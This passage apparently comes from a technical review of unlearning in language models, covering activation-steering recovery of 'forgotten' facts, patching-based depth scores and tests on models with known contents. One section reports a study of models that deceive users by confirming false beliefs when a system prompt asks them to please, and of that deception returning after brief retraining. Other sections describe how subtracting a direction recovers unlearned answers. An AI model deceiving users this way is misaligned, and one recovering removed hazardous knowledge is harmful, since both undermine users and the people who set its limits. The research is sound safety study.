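The subtraction recovered about 50% of the lost score in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. It worked best in the middle and later layers. Random vectors of the same length brought only small and inconsistent gains. Although g came from English questions, it also restored answers in the other four languages. The table gives the best recovery scores from three further experiments, in percent:

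| Model and method | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DPO, g from Chinese questions | 68 | 50 | 42 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 56 | 81 | 42 | 62 | 52 |
| Gemma, NPO | 69 | 63 | 58 | 66 | 51 |

After DPO, g might be little more than a direction for saying "I don't know", and subtracting it might only make the model attempt an answer. This can't explain the results for gradient ascent and NPO, which don't train the model on any such phrase. Recovery in Gemma was lower after these two methods than after DPO, as we would expect from the calculation for the last layer.

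The researchers chose α, the number of layers and the starting layer using the same forget questions that they used for the score. They therefore describe the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover. An attacker would also need the fine-tuned model to compute g, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly. The tuning does less to weaken the result as evidence that the knowledge is still in the model, because choosing a few settings can't supply the answers to 40 different questions.

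Some of the recovered score could come from guessing, for instance when an author's name suggests a nationality. Applying the same subtraction to a reference model would show how much of it does. But guessing probably doesn't account for most of the gain, because answers have to match specific facts about invented people.

The experiment is less informative about how unlearning works, because the researchers subtracted far more than unlearning had added. In Qwen, α was 0.5 for English and Chinese and 0.8 for the other languages, at three layers in a row. If the fine-tuned and unlearned states have a cosine of 0.99, they are only 0.14 apart after normalisation, less than a third of what a single subtraction with α = 0.5 removes. After three such subtractions, a state that was perpendicular to g would have a cosine of −0.87 with it, assuming that g is the same at each layer and the layers add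 nothing in between. In Gemma, α ranged from 0.8 to 1.2. Pushing a model this far from its unlearned behavior can bring back answers even if the measured shift is only part of what suppresses them.

The results apply to small forget sets and simple facts that the models had learned in fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues note that knowledge from pretraining may respond differently.

*Nullify* (2026) uses a similar contrast to make a model forget. It compares the hidden state after a question and its memorised answer with the state after the same question and "I don't know". It then cancels the difference while the model runs. The weights stay the same, so the method suppresses the memorised answer by design.

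### Common shifts after narrow fine-tuning

Unlearning two authors is a form of narrow fine-tuning, which often leaves a common shift even when the training isn't meant to suppress anything. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, none of which had undergone unlearning. The models' training data included false facts about baking, risky financial advice and a game in which the model has to hide a word.

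The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their hidden states in the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. They read the resulting vectors by inserting them into a prompt that makes a model name the content of a hidden state. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the training data, averaged by model and type of training. Adding the vectors to the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests made its answers resemble that data.

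They then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained on. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models with these results and five test prompts, and for 39% with 50 test prompts but no access to the hidden states.

To find out whether the models used this direction, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's component along it with the original model's. With u for the direction, the change is

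h′ = h_tuned + ((h_original − h_tuned) · u) u

This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models. On ordinary text it lowered the loss in two of them, which suggests that the shift is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, for instance, a model can lower its training loss by always representing baking. The control used differences between two hidden states from ordinary chat text, which is a stricter comparison than a random vector. Its effect was near zero in two models and larger in the third, where fine-tuning had changed the hidden states more.

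A common shift alone is therefore not evidence of suppression. The direction from Xiang and colleagues is different because subtracting it brings back forgotten answers. Their study would still benefit from the replacement that Minder and colleagues used, which undoes exactly the measured shift. If the answers returned after that, it would mean the shift itself suppresses them.

Xiang and colleagues report distances only for the forget set, so it is also unclear how specific the shift is to the forgotten authors. Their retain examples probably limit the effect on other questions. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no trace.

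### Unlearning a deceptive behavior

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove a deceptive behavior from models while keeping their factual knowledge. They studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Both answer many factual questions correctly when asked neutrally, but confirm the user's mistaken belief when the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) tells them to keep the user happy.

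The main comparison method, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to produce under pressure the answer and reasoning it gave in the neutral setting. On questions outside the training set, NPO reduced deception from 67% to 2.5% in QwQ, but only from 50% to 25% in the DeepSeek model. Distillation reduced it to 0.7% in QwQ and 2.5% in the DeepSeek model.

Tang and Khanna then compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt, at every eighth layer. For each layer, they computed the difference in means between prompts with pressure and neutral ones. This direction describes the context, unlike a suppression direction, which compares a model before and after unlearning. The table shows how it changed with distillation:

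| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1, distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the original and unlearned models' directions, layer 8 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Average projection under pressure, layer 56, original model | +176 | +210 |
| Average projection under pressure, layer 56, unlearned model | −171 | −126 |

Linear probes still distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 99% in the original models. Tang and Khanna conclude that the models still detect the pressure, and that unlearning adds a shift in the late layers that counteracts it.

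Cosines of 0.88 and 0.95 correspond to angles of about 28 and 18 degrees, so the early direction has changed but remains similar. The reversal at layer 56 is large, but interpreting it requires the projection of neutral prompts, which the study does not report. Distillation trains the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. If neutral prompts also have a projection of around −170 in QwQ, the pressured states have moved to where the neutral ones are, but if the neutral projection is near zero, they have moved well past them. Tang and Khanna also did not test cause and effect, which they could have done by restoring the original projection at layer 56 and checking whether the deception returned.

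The probes' high accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because most neutral prompts lack the instruction to please the user and a probe only has to detect whether that instruction is present. The unlearned models made less use of this information. Under pressure, QwQ mentioned the user in 99.8% of its reasoning texts before distillation and in 34% afterward. It also kept only 2 of the 30 secrets that a system prompt had told it to keep, down from 27. Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, avoids this by adding an acknowledgement of the pressure to the reasoning and by also training on harmless system prompts. With PACT, QwQ kept 28 secrets and deceived in 1.0% of cases. Tang and Khanna did not measure hidden states after PACT, NPO or DPO, so the reversal may be specific to distillation and its variants.

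The deception returned quickly with further training. After ten steps on deceptive examples from the forget set, the share of answers flagged by an automatic check rose from 1.1% to 65% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 83% in the DeepSeek model. Tang and Khanna suggest that a few steps are enough because they only have to cancel the late shift. But some of the increase is new learning, since the same examples also made the original models answer deceptively on 44% and 31%, respectively, of the questions they had previously answered without deception, and those questions were probably the hardest to change.

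Training on 100 of the models' own honest answers left the flagged share at 2.2% and 5.8%. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that unlearning was less stable in networks that represent logical clauses, where even fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could restore erased ones. The weights moved consistently along the same line as the change from erasure, which random drift would not explain.

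### Steering with anonymised questions

*Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attempt to recover answers using only the unlearned model. The method replaces the names in a question with unrelated ones and subtracts the average hidden state on these anonymised versions from the hidden state on the original question. It then adds the resulting vector back while the model produces the first token of its answer. This strengthens the topic in the hidden state, whereas Xiang and colleagues remove the suppression.

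The results differed between the three data sets. The first test used a Llama-2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, with 62 questions and 2,000 sampled answers to each. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the frequency of an answer's words predicted whether it was correct. This score is the probability that a correct answer ranks above a wrong one. It rose from 0.75 to 0.92 with the vector, and was 0.98 for the model before unlearning. The second test used the small model Phi-1.5, and for almost all of the 40 TOFU questions, correct answers became rarer or stayed as rare as before. For the third test, the researchers used the editing method ROME to replace single facts in GPT-2-XL with false ones. Steering weakened the false answers but did not bring back the true ones.

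Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the subject. A model connects the characters and places of Harry Potter in many ways, but it may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence. The later success on TOFU suggests that the type of vector matters too. A vector for the author's name can't help much if the model already recognises the name and suppresses the answer because of it. The two TOFU experiments show that one failed attempt at steering is poor evidence that knowledge is gone. They also used different models and unlearning methods, so it's unclear which difference explains the later success.

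### Claims to erase activation signatures

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, claim to go beyond suppression. Their method, KIF, collects MLP activations on prompts about a person, in this case one of 11 musicians or bands. It subtracts the average of artificial random activations from the average on these prompts and scales the result to length one. They call this vector d the subject's signature. During generation, KIF changes the activation to

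h′ = h + α(h · d)d

At the starting value, α = −1, this is directional ablation. A gate applies it only when the projection on d is unusually high. KIF then trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the resulting refusals, using DPO and a term that penalises any probability the model assigns to the subject's name. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

The researchers call the result "true erasure" if the model names the subject in at most 5% of its answers and has an EL10 score below 1. EL10 summarises how much probability the name receives in the first steps of an answer. Llama 8B never named the subject and had an EL10 of 0.066. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had an EL10 of 11.03, so they class its result as obfuscation, their word for suppression.

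Both measures describe the model's output. The training directly penalises the probability of the name, so a low EL10 shows that the training worked, but a model that kept its knowledge and suppressed it well would get the same score. Mahmood and colleagues did measure how well the signature separates activations about a subject from others, and the separation was nearly perfect in most of the layers they list, which shows that the signature works as a detector. But they don't report how the separation changed after unlearning, and they would need that result to support a claim that they erased the signature.

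The classification is also inconsistent. The text describes Llama and Mistral models as showing true erasure at every size, but the results list the 3-billion-parameter Llama model as obfuscation, with an EL10 of 3.06. When the researchers left out parts of the loss, two versions of Llama 8B met both conditions for true erasure but received other labels.

On TOFU, KIF reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.29 for NPO. Forget quality is the p-value of TOFU's statistical test against the reference model, so 0.99 means the test found no difference, not that 99% of the knowledge is gone. KIF still scored higher than the other methods, and the result shows that it can closely imitate the reference model's probabilities.

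Mahmood and colleagues ran each experiment once, on models compressed to 4-bit weights, and did not test relearning or attacks on the unlearned model. KIF trains towards refusals with DPO. In Gemma, Xiang and colleagues recovered most of the score lost to DPO by subtracting one direction per layer. Applying the same subtraction to a KIF model, with a direction estimated from other subjects, would test erasure more fairly than measuring the name's probability.

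## Locating unlearning by moving hidden states between models

Subtracting a direction can show that an unlearned model still holds an answer, but not at which layer the answer becomes unusable. Comparing hidden states layer by layer doesn't identify that layer either. Suppose a hidden state has a component of length 10 and a small perpendicular component, 0.1 or −0.1, that decides between "Paris" and "Rome". Setting the small component to zero removes the fact, but the cosine between the old and new states is still 0.99995. Adding a long vector can lower the cosine sharply without removing any information.

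Activation patching between models tests directly whether one model can still produce the answer from another model's hidden state.

### Centred kernel alignment

To compute centred kernel alignment, or CKA, let the matrix X hold one model's hidden states, with one row per input, and let Y hold another model's states on the same inputs. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, the version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, use most is

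CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each model and taking the cosine between the two lists. As *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains, comparing pairs in this way avoids having to align the two models' coordinates. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applies CKA to hidden states before and after unlearning.

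CKA stays at 1 if a researcher rotates all the hidden states in the same way, although later layers that expect the old orientation may no longer be able to use them. It can also fall almost to zero when nearly all the states are unchanged. If 1,000 states of equal length are spread evenly around a circle and one is moved very far away, CKA drops to about √2/999, or 0.0014, although the other 999 stay where they were. Davari et al. (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, likewise found that CKA can change greatly while a model's behavior stays almost the same.

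*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) argues that model stitching is more suitable than such measures for studying hidden states. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Patching between a model and its unlearned version is a simple form of stitching that needs no trained connection, because the unlearned version is derived from the original model and shares its coordinates.

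### Restoring one component at a time

In an early study of this kind, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) looked at the parts inside each layer. They call the output vectors of MLP neurons "value vectors" and the neurons' activations "coefficients". Value vectors are weights that may store facts, and coefficients depend on the input and determine which value vectors the model uses.

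They made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games, with DPO and gradient difference. They then copied one kind of component at a time from the original model into the unlearned one, in five neighboring layers. To measure the effect, they compared logits with the original model's over the next 30 tokens, for ten questions per concept:

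recovery = 1 − (squared error after restoring) / (squared error before restoring)

Restoring attention in one layer also changes the inputs of later MLPs. Hong and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment while holding the other components at their unlearned values:

| Restored component | Recovery, other components free | Recovery, other components held |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
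| Attention outputs | above 0.3 to 0.4 | up to about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients in the last layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | above 0.9 at best | not applicable |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors intact and changes how the model retrieves it, mainly through the coefficients in the last layers.

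The result for the value vectors shows that changes to these weights, at least in any five neighboring layers, contribute almost nothing to the effect. The result for the coefficients is weaker evidence about where unlearning happens. A coefficient in the last layer depends on that layer's input, so it changes if training has altered anything earlier. Copying the original model's coefficients into the last layers therefore also copies the results of its earlier layers' computation, and the output would recover even if all the damage were in the first half of the model.

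A smaller problem is that, if the score uses raw logits, part of the error may have no effect on what the model writes. For example, adding 5 to every logit produces a squared error of 25 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The unlearning was not specific to the chosen concepts. Hong and colleagues also tested four unlearning methods, including NPO, by comparing the wording of answers before and after unlearning. As training continued, answers about the concept and answers to unrelated questions both moved further from their original wording.

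### Exchanging the early layers

Sharma and Trivedi replaced the hidden states at every token position at once, so inserting the original model's states after layer l is the same as running the original model's layers up to l and the unlearned model's layers after that. If the lost answers return, either unlearning acted within the first l layers or the later layers can't reproduce its effect from the original states. To tell these apart, Sharma and Trivedi also ran the unlearned model's early layers followed by the original model's late ones.

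Sharma and Trivedi tested versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned biology. One method, SimNPO, is a variant of NPO that averages the log-probability over the length of the answer and doesn't use the original model. The SimNPO model scored 46% on WMDP-Biology, compared with 65% for the original. When hidden states from the original model were moved into the SimNPO model, accuracy rose back to the original level between layers 11 and 13 of 32. In the opposite direction, the first 16 unlearned layers were needed to reproduce the drop in accuracy. Restoring the best single layer raised accuracy to 55%, the best four neighboring layers to 62%, and eight layers to between 62% and 64%. They infer that SimNPO's change is spread over about eight to ten layers.

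These layers are in the first half of the model, even though SimNPO's loss is computed on the model's outputs. Xiang and colleagues measured a fall in cosine similarity in late layers, and this result is another reason not to infer from that fall that unlearning acts in late layers. However, they used DPO, a different model and fictional facts.

Like restored layers, the original model's states may already contain the answer. Sharma and Trivedi tried to check this by shuffling the answer options in the original model's copy of the question. If the correct option moved from B to D, for example, they looked at whether the unlearned model chose B or D. With states from layer 6, the RMU model chose the letter that was correct in the shuffled question 60.6% of the time and the letter that was correct in the unshuffled one 12.6% of the time. They conclude that the answer came from the original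 model's states.

The control can't support this conclusion. The researchers replaced the states at every position, so the remaining layers received only the shuffled question. Those layers would have chosen the shuffled letter even if they had supplied all the knowledge themselves. The original model's states only had to supply the question, and much of the computation needed to answer it may happen after layer 6 of 32.

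When Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the states at the last five positions, accuracy stayed at 29.9%, so at layer 6 the information later layers needed was at earlier positions. Patching results therefore depend on both the layer and the positions replaced.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues patch in the opposite direction, inserting the unlearned model's states into the full model, which has learned both the forget and retain sets and can still express the facts. If the full model keeps giving the right answer, the inserted states still contain the information it needs. They use the reference model to set the scale for this measurement.

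They first split each TOFU answer into a beginning and the fact itself, for example "predominantly writes in the genre of" and "historical fiction". They then give the models the question and the correct answer up to each token of the fact, and measure the probability of that token without generating any text.

The first stage finds the layers that carry the fact. At one layer, Lee and colleagues replace the full model's states with the reference model's, but only at the positions that predict the fact's tokens. They then measure

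Δ₁(l) = average over the fact's tokens of ( log p_full − log p_patched )

If Δ₁(l) is large, the full model's states at layer l contain information about the fact, and the reference model's states lack it. Lee and colleagues keep the layers where Δ₁(l) exceeds 0.05, which is a fall of about 5% in the probability per token. In a 16-layer Llama model, an average of 10.9 layers per question passed this threshold. They excluded the 6 of 400 questions for which no layer passed.

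The second stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's states, which gives Δ₂(l). The erasure ratio for each layer is

r(l) = Δ₂(l) / Δ₁(l), limited to the range from 0 to 1

A ratio of 1 means that the unlearned model's states harm the prediction at least as much as those of a model that never learned the fact. A ratio of 0 means that they do no harm. The score for one question is the average over the selected layers, weighted by Δ₁:

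score = Σ Δ₁(l) · r(l) / Σ Δ₁(l)

A model's Unlearning Depth Score is the average of its question scores. If no ratio reaches its limits, the weights cancel the divisors and a question's score is ΣΔ₂ / ΣΔ₁. Layers where the reference model's states do the most harm therefore count most, and these tend to be the late layers.

### The "historical fiction" example

Lee and colleagues give the numbers for one question in a model that DPO had trained to prefer "I don't know". They compare patching with the logit lens, for which Δ is the difference in log-probability when the full model's output matrix reads the state directly. The table shows every second layer from 5 to 15, counting from 0:

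| Layer | Δ₁, patching | Δ₁, lens | Δ₂, patching | Δ₂, lens | Ratio, patching | Ratio, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.05 | 0.375 | | 0.250 | | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | 0.312 | −0.059 | 0.812 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 1.375 | 0.039 | 1.375 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 1.250 | 0.088 | 2.062 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.926 | 0.299 | 2.465 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

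For patching, the Δ₁ values in the table add up to 4.249 and the limited Δ₂ values to 0.862, which gives a score of 0.203. The published score, which includes all the layers, is 0.209. The logit lens gives a score of 0.801, which classes the fact as mostly erased even though the full model can still largely recover it.

At layer 13, the fact is less readable through the lens in the unlearned model than in the reference model, which never learned it. But the full model's last two layers turn the unlearned model's states into a good prediction. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can shift or rotate hidden states so that the output matrix no longer decodes them correctly, while the remaining layers can restore their usual form.

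In the last row, patching and the logit lens must agree, because no layer follows layer 15 and the patched state goes straight to the final normalisation and the output matrix. The reference model's state reduces the probability per token to 18% of its original value, but the unlearned model's state reduces it only to 65%. The unlearned model therefore still assigns "historical fiction" a much higher probability than the reference model does when both are given the start of the answer. The example shows that the logit lens fails at middle layers, but it does not show that patching found a fact missing from the output, because measuring the output probability in the same way would have detected it.

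### How well the score detects knowledge

To test whether the score changes in proportion to how much a model has learned, Lee and colleagues replaced the unlearned model with models trained on only part of the forget set. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, leaving out 10% of the forget set gave a score of 0.153, and leaving out half gave 0.496. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.101 and 0.455. A model trained on none of the forget set scores 1 by definition, because it is the reference model.

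They also compared 20 measures on 30 models trained with the forget data and 30 trained without it, all based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Faithfulness is the area under the ROC curve for telling the two groups apart, where chance is 0.5. The depth score reached 0.971, the ratio between correct and false answers from TOFU 0.947, the logit lens 0.927 and CKA 0.648. They then used 150 models unlearned with eight methods to test how stable each measure is when the weights are compressed to 4 bits or the model is trained on the forget set again. The depth score also came first in this test.

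The low result for CKA partly reflects how the researchers had to turn a similarity into an erasure score. They computed how much of the gap between the full and reference models the unlearned model had closed:

( CKA(unlearned, reference) − CKA(full, reference) ) / ( 1 − CKA(full, reference) )

Suppose CKA between the full and reference models is 0.98. If unlearning removes every trace of the fact but also disturbs the hidden states enough to lower the similarity to 0.97, the formula gives a negative number, which counts as no erasure.

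Faithfulness is less relevant to suppression than it may appear. Some of the 60 models had learned the forget set in ordinary training and the others had not, but none was suppressing that knowledge. The score separates the two groups, which shows that it responds to knowledge, but a suppressed fact may look different in the hidden states from one that training never touched.

### Scores by method and question

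Lee and colleagues report a depth score for each method at its best setting, which they chose based on memorisation, privacy and general ability, not depth. AltPO is a form of DPO that trains the model to give a plausible false answer instead of the true one. UNDIAL lowers the correct token's logit in the original model's output and trains the model to reproduce the adjusted output.

| Method | Depth score |
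|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 |
| AltPO | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.686 |
| RMU | 0.667 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
| Gradient difference | 0.515 |
| Ordinary training on "I don't know" | 0.251 |

A threshold of 0.77 best separates models trained with the forget set from those trained without it. By this standard, only UNDIAL and AltPO erased the facts. But the ranking depends heavily on the settings. With a higher learning rate, NPO's score rises by 0.199, to about 0.82. UNDIAL ranks first, but it does poorly on another measure, which uses statistical tests of whether a model saw certain texts and compares the results with those for the reference model. On this scale, where 1 means the results are the same, UNDIAL scores only 0.091, compared with 0.952 for AltPO. UNDIAL's hidden states may have changed a great deal without coming to resemble those of a model that never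 learned the facts.

Scores also vary by type of question. In one model trained on "I don't know", the average score was 0.624 for the 21 yes-or-no questions but between 0.025 and 0.049 for names, titles, biographical details and descriptions. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works like a negation of "yes" and therefore changes deeper layers, whereas it is unrelated in meaning to a person's name.

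A simpler explanation is the position of the fact in the answer. In a yes-or-no question, the fact is the first word, where the model has learned to write "I" to begin a refusal. In most other questions, the test supplies a beginning such as "The author's full name is", so the fact comes after the point where the model would start to decline. If this explanation is right, supplying "The answer is" first should lower the score for the yes-or-no questions.

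### What the score can miss

Outside test sets such as TOFU, there is often no reference model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried the second stage alone, averaging Δ₂ over all layers. The new ranking of the 150 models correlated with the original at 0.994, so the reference model hardly affects the order. But it defines what scores of 0 and 1 mean, and without that a single model's score is hard to interpret.

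Limiting each ratio to 1 hides differences above 1. Suppose the reference model's state lowers the log-probability by 1.3 and an RMU model's state lowers it by 6. The ratio is 4.6, but the score counts it as 1. The RMU state may cause such a large drop because a long added vector dominates it, and removing that vector restored much of the lost accuracy in Zephyr-7B. A high depth score means that the full model can't use the state as it stands, and successful suppression at that layer would have the same effect. Subtracting the common shift and patching the state again would help to distinguish suppression from removal.

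The score can also be too low. The patch covers only the positions that predict the fact, so the full model keeps its own states at earlier positions, such as the author's name, and its later layers can retrieve the fact from there through attention. The first stage corrects for this only if the unlearned and reference states interfere with the retrieval equally. A reference model may strongly predict "mystery", which competes with "historical fiction", while an unlearned state might favor no genre, so the full model can still recover the answer. Δ₂ would then be smaller than Δ₁ even though the unlearned state contains nothing about the fact.

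### Patching into a model that never learned the fact

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this last problem by using the reference model as the receiver. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model (the full model) on all of TOFU and another (the reference model) on everything except ten authors. While the reference model processed a question about one of these authors, they replaced its hidden state at the last position with the full model's state from the same layer. The reference model was not trained on these authors, so its own states at other positions can't supply the answer. If it produces the right token, the information must have come from the inserted state.

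On its own, the reference model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the answers, since many are ordinary words or repeat the question. With the full model's states, it predicted all of them. This is expected at the last layer, where only the normalisation and the output matrix remain, so how early the exchange begins to work is more informative.

Kim and colleagues define a boundary for each token t. Let R(k, h) be the token that the reference model ranks first when it continues from the state h after layer k. With hₖ for the full model's state, the boundary is

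the smallest l for which R(k, hₖ) = t at every layer k from l onward

Kim and colleagues call the processing before the boundary "formation" and the processing after it "readout." Readout must rely on general abilities, because a model that was never trained on the fact can do it. The boundary varied widely among the tokens that the reference model could not predict on its own. They conclude that unlearning should disrupt formation and leave readout alone, and that no fixed layer can be right for every answer.

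The boundary does not show where the fact is stored. The model may retrieve the fact at the author's name several layers before the boundary and later pass it to the last position through attention. Patching only the last position detects the fact only after it arrives there. A state just before the boundary may also contain most of the answer without making it the top token. Formation therefore means everything that must happen, at any position, before the hidden state at the last position is enough to produce the answer.

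The same experiment could improve the depth score. The reference model could not complete the forgotten fact from its own knowledge, so if it produced the answer from an unlearned model's state, the state must have contained the answer. A failure to produce it would be harder to interpret, because a suppressing vector could also prevent the reference model from reading out an answer that the state contains.

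### Unlearning at a different layer for each token

Kim and colleagues built an unlearning method, also called TULIP, on this result. Finding the true boundary requires a reference model, so they use the logit lens to estimate the boundary as the earliest layer from which the answer token stays ranked first. In their comparison, the logit lens located the true boundary better than two lenses that require training.

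This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that the lens is misleading. The lens failed in the "historical fiction" example because unlearning had shifted the hidden states, but Kim and colleagues apply it to the model before unlearning, whose states still have their usual form.

At the estimated boundary, TULIP trains the normalised hidden state to be perpendicular to the answer token's column w in the output matrix. The forget loss is

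mean of cos( LN(h), w )²

A second term keeps hidden states on retain data close to their original values at every layer. The loss at layer l can't change later layers, so it doesn't update the readout layers for that token. The effect resembles directional ablation with a different direction for every answer token, built into the weights by training.

The table gives forget quality on TOFU, the p-value from the comparison with the reference model, averaged over three runs for Llama-3.1-8B. LUNAR trains one layer to add a difference in means that leads the model to say it can't answer:

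| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

TULIP also preserved answers to other questions at least as well as the other methods. Its advantage was less consistent in a 3-billion-parameter model, where it scored 0.16 with 20 authors and LUNAR scored 0.37. In one example, the TULIP model gave an author the same wrong name as the reference model, while the RMU and SimNPO models still gave the true name.

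Choosing the layer separately for each token worked better than using any single layer for all tokens, and moving the loss earlier or later than the estimated boundary lowered forget quality. Kim and colleagues explain that an earlier loss acts before the state aligns with the answer's column, so later layers can still create the alignment. By this reasoning, the fact exists before the boundary in a form that the loss doesn't measure. Training may have removed that form too, or only the step that converts it into the answer token.

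They also moved the losses of other methods to the estimated boundary. In a single run, RMU's forget quality rose from 0.088 to 0.394 and NPO's from 0.394 to 0.545. NPO's gain is within the variation between runs, since its three runs without the change averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.17. The effect on other knowledge is clearer for gradient difference, whose score on questions it should still answer rose from 0.797 to 0.944, which is about the same as the reference model's score.

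The results on WMDP are more modest. In Zephyr-7B, TULIP lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 26.7% on computer security and from 64.7% to 37.0% on biology, where it remained well above guessing. After unlearning biology, the model also lost about six points on MMLU. RMU lowered biology accuracy only to 45.2%, but the comparison was unfavorable to it. Kim and colleagues used retain texts from the same subject, which makes the task harder for RMU, and searched only layers 20 to 25 with coefficients from 2 to 7. Dang and colleagues had found that ordinary RMU fails at these layers of the same model with a coefficient of 6.5.

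TULIP's forget quality with ten authors stayed high for reworded questions (0.81) and when Kim and colleagues compressed the weights to 8 bits (0.92), but fell to 0.30 at 4 bits. They suspect that a change along a single direction is too small to survive coarse rounding. Forget quality is a p-value that falls whenever the model's probabilities differ from the reference model's, so a drop alone doesn't show that the forgotten answers returned. Compressing to 8 bits also raised RMU's forget quality from 0.14 to 0.50, although rounding is unlikely to have erased any facts.

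## Checking the measurements on models whose contents are known

Measures of unlearning are hard to check because nobody knows how much an unlearned model still contains. One remedy is to test them on models whose contents are known. Dorna et al. and Lee et al. did this with models trained with and without the forget set, but none of those models was suppressing anything. Kaleem added models that have mostly stopped giving the answers but must still contain the facts.

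### Full, reference and frozen-layer models

Kaleem invented 156 people and assigned each one of 12 birth cities, such as Paris, Cairo or Oslo. Each city's name is a single token, so he could score a probe, the logit lens and the model's own answer on the same token. Random guessing is right about 8% of the time.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 28 layers and 596 million parameters. For each, the full model learned the cities of 108 people, 48 of whom make up the forget set. The reference model went through the same fine-tuning without those 48 people and named the right city for only 2% to 6% of them. Another 48 people, about whom no model learned anything, served as a control group.

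To make models that hide the facts, Kaleem applied NPO to the full model but let it change only the late layers, which were the last layer or the last three in GPT-2 and the last layer or the last seven in Qwen3. The hidden states that enter these layers are identical to the full model's for every input, so any information they held about the cities is still there. If a measure can't distinguish these frozen-layer models from the reference model, a good result on that measure isn't evidence that another model has lost its knowledge.

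### Comparing models at the same degree of forgetting

Training for longer or with a higher learning rate usually causes more forgetting and more damage, so the ranking of two methods can depend on the settings. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) used RMU and an output-based method to train a model that answers questions about images. RMU was clearly better at one learning rate and clearly worse at a rate five times as high.

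Kaleem therefore compared models at a matched operating point. For each run, he used the first checkpoint that had at most 15% accuracy on the forget set, at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the retain set, and at most 1.2 times the full model's perplexity on ordinary sentences.

The frozen-layer models met these conditions easily, but the real methods often did not. On GPT-2, two of three NPO runs succeeded, while RMU and gradient difference failed. On Qwen3, RMU barely met the conditions after Kaleem extended its training from 600 to 1,500 steps. Most NPO runs needed a looser perplexity limit of 1.35, which he chose after the first attempt failed. The comparison of real methods therefore depends on five NPO runs and one RMU run.

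Each measure gives one score per person in the forget set, and Kaleem compared two models' scores using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the tested model is higher than a randomly chosen one from the reference model, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the measure doesn't distinguish the models, and one below 0.5 means the tested model tends to score lower.

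With 48 people per model, the AUROC between two equivalent models has a standard deviation of about 0.06 from chance alone, if the scores are independent and have no ties. This agrees with Kaleem's repeated runs of the reference model, which mostly scored between 0.44 and 0.56 against each other.

### Behavior misses what internal measures detect

Answer accuracy did not distinguish the frozen-layer models from the reference model. Its AUROC was 0.52 to 0.55 on the phrasings used in training and 0.51 to 0.58 on reworded questions. Someone who only asked the models questions would have concluded that the facts were gone.

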